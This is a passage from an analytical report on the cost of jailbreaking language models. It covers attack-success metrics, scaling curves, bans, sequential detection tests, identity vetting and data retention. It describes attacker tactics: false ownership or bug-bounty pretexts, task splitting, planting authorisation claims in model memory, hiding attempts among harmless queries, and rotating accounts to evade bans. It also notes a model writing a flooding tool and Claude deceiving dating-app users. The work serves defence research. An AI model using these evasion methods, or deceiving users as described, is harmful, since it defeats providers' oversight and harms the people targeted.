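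### Measuring the attacker's effort

Attack success rate (ASR) counts a success on the first attempt the same as one on the 10,000th, and several 2026 papers propose measures that account for effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives full credit for a success in one step and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the number of additional steps. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares attacks at the same number of calls to the target, because many published comparisons use each attack's default budget. Counting calls is useful to a provider that wants to set a rate limit, but it ignores prompt length and the cost of the attacker's own models.

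*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots success rate against computation and reports how much computation an attack needs to reach 50%. If every attempt uses the same computation, the typical curve reaches 50% at 100 attempts. Dividing every p by 100 moves that point to 10,000 attempts, so the measure captures a change in the offset well. A second threshold would make it possible to calculate the exponent, b. If the attacker needs k times as much computation to reach 75% as to reach 50%, AFR has halved and b is log 2/log k, which is 0.30 for k = 10.

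*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort per successful jailbreak, calculated as the average effort per request divided by the attack success rate (ASR). The defence uses a small model trained to look for signs of manipulation over a whole conversation and to weigh a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's intent before each answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average ASR of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%, with no loss of helpfulness on harmless but sensitive prompts. The effort per successful jailbreak rose between 3.1-fold and 122-fold, depending on the attack.

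The 122-fold increase is based on very few successes. That attack's ASR fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, or two of the 120 test requests, and a third success would have lowered the ratio by about a third. The unit of effort also differs between attacks, for example conversation turns for one and search rounds for another, so these ratios don't translate directly into money.

A further weakness of the measure is that it depends on the attacker's budget when requests differ in difficulty. For a single request with a fixed p, average effort divided by ASR is exactly 1/p, wherever the attacker stops. But on the typical curve, which mixes easy and hard requests, a defence that divides every p by 100 raises the cost per success less than sevenfold if the attacker gives up after 10,000 attempts per request. The cap hides most of the defence's effect because the attacker abandons the hardest requests before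 making enough attempts to break them.

Miah and colleagues also tested repeated single-turn attacks. Against the undefended Llama model, ASR was 67.5% after three attempts and 90.8% after ten. With the defence, it was 11.7% after three, 21.7% after five and 38.3% after ten, with no sign of levelling off. If the requests that had not yet succeeded kept doing so at the same average rate, ASR against the defended model would reach 67.5% after about 23 attempts, compared with three for the undefended model. Needing about eight times as many attempts is a useful obstacle, but a script could easily make that many.

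### Does extra spending stop paying off?

In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) fitted attack success with curves that level off. Suppose an attacker who spends M dollars has a success rate of 60% · (1 − exp(−M/10)), which levels off at 60%. A tenfold price increase would cut the success rate from 60% to 38% for an attacker with $100, but leave it at 60% for one with $1,000. Under a power law, the same increase doubles AFR for both attackers. If success does level off, high prices only deter attackers with small budgets, and the level where success stops rising matters more than the price.

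Wang and colleagues also found that attacks that rewrite prompts tend to use computation more efficiently than those that optimise text mathematically. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harms, so if every query has the same price, some harms are much cheaper to elicit than others.

The tests of Anthropic's models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also suggest diminishing returns. In the strongest attack, a three-step tree search, the first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. The count for Fable 5 includes some answers that the judges later rejected. Franco concludes that more rounds help the attacker little.

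A three-step search is too short to support that conclusion for an attacker with thousands of attempts. Under a power law, most successes also come early, but AFR never stops falling. Franco's results show that early attempts yield the most successes for their cost, which is true under both kinds of curve.

Franco also abandoned a longer attack on Fable 5.1 after running out of credit. The attack used up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams, so an attacker who wants one answer needs at most 96 queries to the target. Testing all 7,826 requests could take about 750,000. High prices therefore restrict independent testers, who have to cover many requests, far more than they restrict attackers.

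### Do real attackers retry thousands of times?

The best public evidence comes from records that hackers accidentally exposed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analyses prompt logs and other files left by coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The hackers mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so providers' rate limits and prices would have applied to them.

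Few of these attackers seem to have needed many attempts. Cisco Talos found no elaborate encodings or disguises. Attackers often succeeded with an unverified claim to own the target system, or by describing the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to report flaws. Others split a task into harmless-looking parts. One stored a claim of authorisation in the model's memory, so that it applied to every later session. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by a member of Google's threat intelligence team, also describes attackers who posed as students in a hacking competition.

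When a model did resist, the hackers argued with it or went elsewhere. One was building a tool to flood websites with traffic and kept pressing the model through a long series of refusals, but the model had already written the basic tool by then. Another spent a long time trying to persuade a guarded model, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. For that person, a jailbreak was worth no more effort than switching models would take.

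Attackers could probably automate retries if they had to. One user ran an AI-written tool that tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and another user's scanner had passed line 18 million of its target list. People who work at that scale would have little difficulty sending 10,000 queries.

The sample is limited to people careless enough to expose their files, and to fraud and hacking, where plausible excuses are easy to find. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would face stronger safeguards and have fewer innocent explanations. Large-scale automated attacks also exist, at least among testers, and the UK AI Security Institute used hundreds of thousands of queries to beat Anthropic's classifiers. At 50 queries a minute, 300,000 queries take about four days.

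Many of these users may not pay per query. The title of the Talos team's podcast episode about its findings, *I Pay You $200 a Month!*, suggests that at least one attacker had a flat-rate subscription. Under such a plan, each extra attempt is free, so only the usage limit restricts retries.

### Falling prices

Defences that work by making attacks expensive also weaken as AI gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of an attempt fell that fast, a defence that made attacks a hundred times as expensive would be cancelled out in about 1.8 years (log 100/log 13).

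As prices fall, an attacker with a constant budget could make 13 times as many attempts after a year, which would reduce AFR by 54% on the typical curve. A budget that leaves 13% of requests unbroken today would leave about 6% after one year and 3% after two. If the exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.3, AFR would fall by only 23% a year.

Epoch's estimate is for the cheapest model at a fixed level of ability, and the price of a particular guarded model may fall much more slowly or not at all. A cheaper model that replaces it may have better safeguards, or none if its weights are public. The estimate applies more directly to the attacker's judge, because grading answers requires a roughly constant level of ability and the attacker can use any model that has it.

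A limit of 50 queries a minute stays the same whatever a query costs, so rate limits don't automatically weaken as queries get cheaper. But honest customers will want to send more queries as the price falls, and a provider that raises its limits to meet that demand gives attackers the same increase. Falling query prices affect laboratory tests less, because they don't make reagents cheaper or cells grow faster.

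## What can a provider learn from an account that keeps failing?

Rate limits and prices apply equally to every query, but an attacker's queries fail far more often than anyone else's. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the attacker fails about 10,000 times on average before the first success, and each failure can leave a refusal or a blocked answer in the provider's records. A single failure looks like any other refused query, so some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 also triggered many flags during development, which is why the institute recommends monitoring traffic in batches.

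### A race between success and a ban

Suppose that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability h. An attempt can then end in a success, with probability p, in a failure and a ban, with probability h(1 − p), or in a failure without consequences. The last outcome leaves the attacker exactly where they were, so only the ratio of the other two matters. The chance that a success comes before the ban is

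p / (p + h(1 − p)).

With h = 1%, an attacker with one account has a 92% chance of succeeding on a request with p = 10%, 50% at p = 1%, 9% at p = 0.1% and 1% at p = 0.01%. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed on all four requests.

On the typical curve, AFR@N = 2N^(−0.3), a 1% chance of a ban on each attempt leaves about 61% of requests unbroken, however long the attacker waits. This assumes a fresh account for each request. If h is the ban chance per attempt, the number of attempts before a ban varies randomly around 1/h, and averaging the curve over that variation gives 2 · Γ(0.7) · h^0.3, or about 65%. That is slightly too high because the formula for the curve exceeds 1 below about ten attempts, and capping it at 1 lowers the result to 61%.

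A fixed budget of 42 attempts would also leave 65% unbroken. This budget is well below the 100 attempts an account lasts on average, because an attacker gains less from an account that happens to survive for 300 attempts than they lose from an early ban.

Even for a very dangerous request, the model can be less reliable at resisting each attempt if the provider bans accounts. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of triggering a ban, and p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 10,000. An attacker with one account then has about a 1% chance of ever succeeding. Without bans, p would have to be one in a million to hold an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts to the same 1%.

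### The price of another account

A banned attacker can open another account. With K accounts, the attacker can expect to make about K/h attempts in total, and the power law applies again with K in place of N.

| Accounts per request | Requests still unbroken (h = 1%) | Equivalent number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 42 |
| 10 | 26% | about 940 |
| 100 | 13% | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6% | about 100,000 |

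Bans therefore make the attacker buy new identities as well as queries, but they don't change the exponent. If a query costs c dollars, an identity costs I dollars, and each attempt has a chance h of triggering a ban, then each attempt costs about c + h · I. At 0.3 cents per query, 10,000 attempts cost $30. With a 1% ban chance, they also use up about 100 identities, which adds $100 if each identity costs $1 and $10,000 if each costs $100. The provider can double that extra cost by detecting failures twice as reliably or by making identities twice as expensive.

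Anonymous accounts seem to be easy to get, at least for organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese AI companies that used Claude's answers to train their own models without permission (illicit distillation). Anthropic attributes 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot's network and more than 1,500 to Xiaomi's. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. These accounts relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses.

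Five thousand accounts with a 1% chance of a ban on each attempt would allow about 500,000 attempts, which on the typical curve would leave only 4% of requests unbroken. The companies wanted training data, not weapons or malware, and few criminals have their resources. But Anthropic says that proxy services open such accounts by the thousand and resell access, so a smaller attacker may be able to rent access to enough accounts.

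The same investigation found that one company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to learn which techniques would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

### Counting flags

The provider needs a rule for deciding when failures justify a ban, and counting them isn't enough because honest customers get flagged too. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, roughly the refusal rate of Anthropic's most efficient classifier system, an honest customer who sends 10,000 queries should expect five flags. If the same classifier flags half of an attacker's attempts, the attacker reaches five flags in ten attempts on average. Banning every account at five flags would catch the attacker quickly, but it would also ban 56% of honest customers by their 10,000th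 query.

A sequential test keeps a running score for each account and updates it after every query, according to how much more likely the result would be from an attacker than from an honest user. With the rates above, a flag is 1,000 times as likely from an attacker (50% against 0.05%), so it adds log 1,000, or 6.9. A query without a flag is about half as likely from an attacker, so it subtracts 0.69, and ten unflagged queries cancel one flag. The score never falls below zero, so an attacker can't build up credit with months of good behaviour.

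Suppose the provider bans an account when its score reaches 13.8, the natural logarithm of one million. If the false alarms are independent, honest users send an average of at least a million queries per wrongful ban. Two flags in a row, or three close together, are enough to reach the threshold. An honest customer's five flags in 10,000 queries are normally so far apart that the score returns to zero between them.

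The test works less well for people whose honest work looks suspicious. The table applies the same rule to four kinds of user. The researcher's flag rate is invented, while the chemist's is the share of very hard chemistry questions that Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly blocked.

| User | Share of queries flagged | Average number of queries before a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 0.05% | about 4 million |
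| Security researcher | 5% | about 200 |
| Chemist who asks only very hard questions | 26% | 11 |
| Attacker who sends only attempts | 50% | 5 |

Raising the threshold by another 6.9 makes wrongful bans of ordinary customers about a thousand times rarer and gives the attacker only two or three more attempts. It protects the chemist much less, because the chemist's score rises almost as steadily as the attacker's.

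### Hiding among harmless queries

An attacker can lower their flag rate by sending harmless queries between attempts. The provider can respond by running several tests at once, each tuned to a different mix of harmless queries and attempts. The next table shows roughly how long the best-tuned test would take to catch an attacker, with the same threshold.

| Attempts as a share of queries | Share of queries flagged | Queries before a ban | Attempts before a ban |
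|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.55% | 1,700 | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | 72,000 | 72 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.055% | 5.7 million | 570 |

Diluting attempts with harmless queries works, but it is expensive and slow. To make 570 attempts instead of five, the attacker has to send 5.7 million queries, which would cost about $17,000 at 0.3 cents each and take 79 days at 50 queries a minute. An attacker who steals a large company's credentials gets the harmless traffic for free. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

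These calculations depend on knowing how often honest customers are flagged. The sensitive tests in the lower rows are meant to detect accounts flagged at as little as 1.1 times the normal rate, and many honest customers must exceed that because of their line of work.

The provider could give known security researchers a separate baseline. If 5% is normal for them, a test that compares 5% with 50% would again produce one wrongful ban per million honest queries. An impostor in that group who sent nothing but attempts would last about 17 attempts instead of five. One who hid each attempt among 99 ordinary security queries would last about 670 attempts, compared with 17 for the same mixture in an ordinary account. The provider therefore has good reason to check who gets the more tolerant baseline.

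Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares this kind of check with the rules for banks. Banks verify customers' identities, establish what activity is normal for each customer, and examine high-risk customers more closely.

Besides flags, a provider can look at how similar an account's queries are. Few honest users would write hundreds of slightly altered copies of one text by hand, but companies send near-identical queries when they process forms or test a prompt, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. Similar queries that keep failing are much harder to explain as honest use.

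### Responses short of a ban

The threshold for a ban has to be high because a mistaken ban locks out a legitimate user, but a milder response can start earlier. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI temporarily runs additional checks on every request from an account with a high volume of potentially risky cybersecurity or biology requests. Further risky activity can extend the period. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also describes training the model so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk.

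This lets the provider use failures to lower p on later attempts. If the provider divides p by ten after the first few flags, the attacker can make up for it with about ten times as many attempts. Continuing to lower p as attempts accumulate would do far more. Suppose p fell to half its original value on the second attempt, a third on the third, and so on. The first 10,000 attempts would then give the attacker about the same chance of success as ten attempts at the original p, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 is about 9.8.

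No published results show that a provider can keep lowering an attacker's chance of success per attempt by making the model more cautious after each failure. A model can't become ten thousand times as cautious without refusing a lot of harmless work, and the attacker can reset the process by changing accounts. But if the system misjudges an honest user, that user gets a more reluctant assistant for a while instead of losing access.

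### Identity checks and vetted access

A government identity document is harder to replace than an email address. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo document and may ask for a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona, a specialist company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can require this check when it detects signs of abuse, such as reselling access, and it bans accounts that fail it.

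Verification also exposes attackers to personal risk beyond the price of an account. A person banned under their own name may find it hard to return. OpenAI says it may investigate users who misuse its models for biology and, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement. Attackers can still borrow or buy someone else's identity, so verification raises I but doesn't make it infinite.

Some capabilities are available only to people who have passed such checks. Anthropic offers the model described in *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI likewise planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first, followed by a programme called Daybreak Blue.

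Providers vet users because even a better classifier often couldn't determine from the text of a query whether it is legitimate. Breaking into a system can be part of a professional security test or a crime, depending, as Anthropic puts it, on who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access:

| Level | Intended work | Who can apply | Approved users |
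|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

The requirements become stricter with each level. A firm applying for Red Team access needs evidence such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability, and must attest that it runs background checks. Defense access currently requires organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which would have cut short the three weeks of attacks with a stolen key.

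Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Independent researchers can't apply for the Red Team level, so someone who develops exploits alone gets less access than a peer at an accredited firm. Approved users still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work.

By design, vetting raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for the people it admits. Whether that is safe depends on how many attackers pass the vetting and on monitoring afterwards. Anthropic requires data retention for most participants and can narrow or withdraw their access.

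### Many accounts, several providers

A test that scores accounts separately can't catch an attacker who makes one attempt from each. Someone with 5,380 accounts, the number in Moonshot's network, could make 5,380 attempts without any account collecting a second flag. On the typical curve, 15% of requests would still be unbroken after that many attempts. If the provider recognised the accounts as one attacker and added up their flags, the test would reach its threshold after about five attempts.

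Linking even some of an attacker's accounts also helps. If each ban removes m − 1 others, K accounts are worth about K/m unlinked ones. Anthropic looks for signs of proxy networks in account metadata and tries to trace the activity to an organisation, so it can act against all the accounts together. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. Linking also causes false alarms, because honest people share offices, payment cards and internet addresses.

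The opposite problem arises when many people share an account. A company that builds an app on a provider's model sends all its customers' queries through one account, so banning that account over one bad customer would cut off the rest. OpenAI therefore lets developers attach a safety identifier to each end user and can block that identifier alone. The developer still has to stop blocked users from registering again, and OpenAI can remove the whole organisation's access after repeated violations.

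Anthropic is stricter about resale where it has relaxed its safeguards. Members of its cyber programme need separate approval to serve customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Cloud platforms split the evidence further. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company processes the data, not Anthropic. Anthropic also requires retention on these platforms for its most capable models, but the records stay with Amazon or Google. An attacker who divides attempts between platforms is harder to recognise unless the companies compare what they see. Members of the cyber programme have to link their cloud accounts to a verified Anthropic account, which solves this problem for the most carefully checked customers.

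Attackers also move between providers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up on extracting cyber capabilities from Fable and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models.

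Providers share some information. Anthropic passed on its findings about a network of fraudulent dating apps to the other AI companies whose models the operators had used. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement between members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use the agreement. Sharing a jailbreak helps another provider fix its classifier, but stopping a banned person from starting again elsewhere would require sharing identities, which would intrude much more on privacy.

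### What the provider has to keep

Many companies buy AI services under zero-retention contracts, which forbid the provider from storing prompts and answers after processing them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its Mythos-class models, including Fable, though it later exempted some customers. Its staff can't read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in specific circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A log the reviewers can't alter records each access.

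A provider can count an account's flagged queries without keeping their text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero-retention agreements, and a sequential test needs only those results and the number of queries. But without the text, the provider can't look for altered copies of one request, rerun a better classifier on old traffic or check whether a flag was a mistake.

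Some misuse produces few flags to count. In the dating-app case, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. According to Anthropic, the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange.

Customers in regulated industries objected to the retention rule because the law or their contracts restrict who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents a compromise, developed with more than 100 of these customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, Anthropic's automated systems search them for patterns, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Anthropic was still preparing the system for release when it launched Mythos 5.2 in November.

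OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for repeated probing and coordination between accounts. It sends the full warning to the customer but only the warning's category and severity to OpenAI, which can use them to decide whether to act.

That difference matters when the customer is the attacker. A bank will want to know that someone has stolen its credentials or that an employee is misusing the model, and its own staff can investigate. A front company would ignore the warning. Sending a signal to the provider as well solves this problem, if the provider is willing to act on evidence it can't read.

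### Wrongful bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure how many accounts Anthropic caught through repeated failures.

Users appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000. That is 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. If Anthropic had been wrong equally often about users who didn't appeal, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. The true number is probably much lower, because someone running thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to contest each ban. But some honest users will have given up without appealing, so 42,000 is probably an undercount.

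An appeal also helps only if the provider can reverse its decision. OpenAI's instructions for developers state that it can't currently unblock an individual safety identifier. Under Private Safety Processing, customers who want to contest a decision may have to share the content they were trying to keep private.

Effective bans make it harder for outside researchers to measure a model's safety unless providers exempt approved testers, as they did for the UK AI Security Institute. An outsider who tried to measure ASR@N over 10,000 attempts would look just like an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks the providers' usage policies, and that promises not to punish good-faith research may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

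### Bans that come too late

The ban model assumes an immediate response. If a person has to review the case first, the attacker can continue in the meantime. At 50 queries a minute, a one-hour delay allows 3,000 attempts, which leaves 18% of requests unbroken on the typical curve. A one-day delay allows 72,000 attempts and leaves 7%. At five queries a minute, the one-hour delay allows 300 attempts and leaves 36%. A rate limit that a patient attacker could otherwise wait out is therefore useful when it reduces the number of attempts made before a review. The provider can also pause the account automatically and let a person decide later whether to ban it.

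A ban can't take back answers the attacker already has, so bans work better against projects that need many answers. An attacker who wants a single working exploit may need only one. Suppose a project needs 50 different answers, each try has a 10% chance of succeeding, and each failed try has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's only account banned. The attacker then has a 92% chance of getting any one answer before a ban, but only a 1.3% chance of getting all 50. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI research suggesting that building a biological weapon would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months, which leaves time to intervene.

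An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can mostly avoid being caught by failure counts, because p is then close to 1 and few attempts fail. They can search for the jailbreak from accounts they expect to lose and then use it from a clean one, much as the company with the 12,000 trial requests tested its techniques before the main campaign. But the records of the search include the successful trials as well as the failed ones. If the provider still has the text when it notices the search, it can find the methods that worked and train its classifiers to block them.
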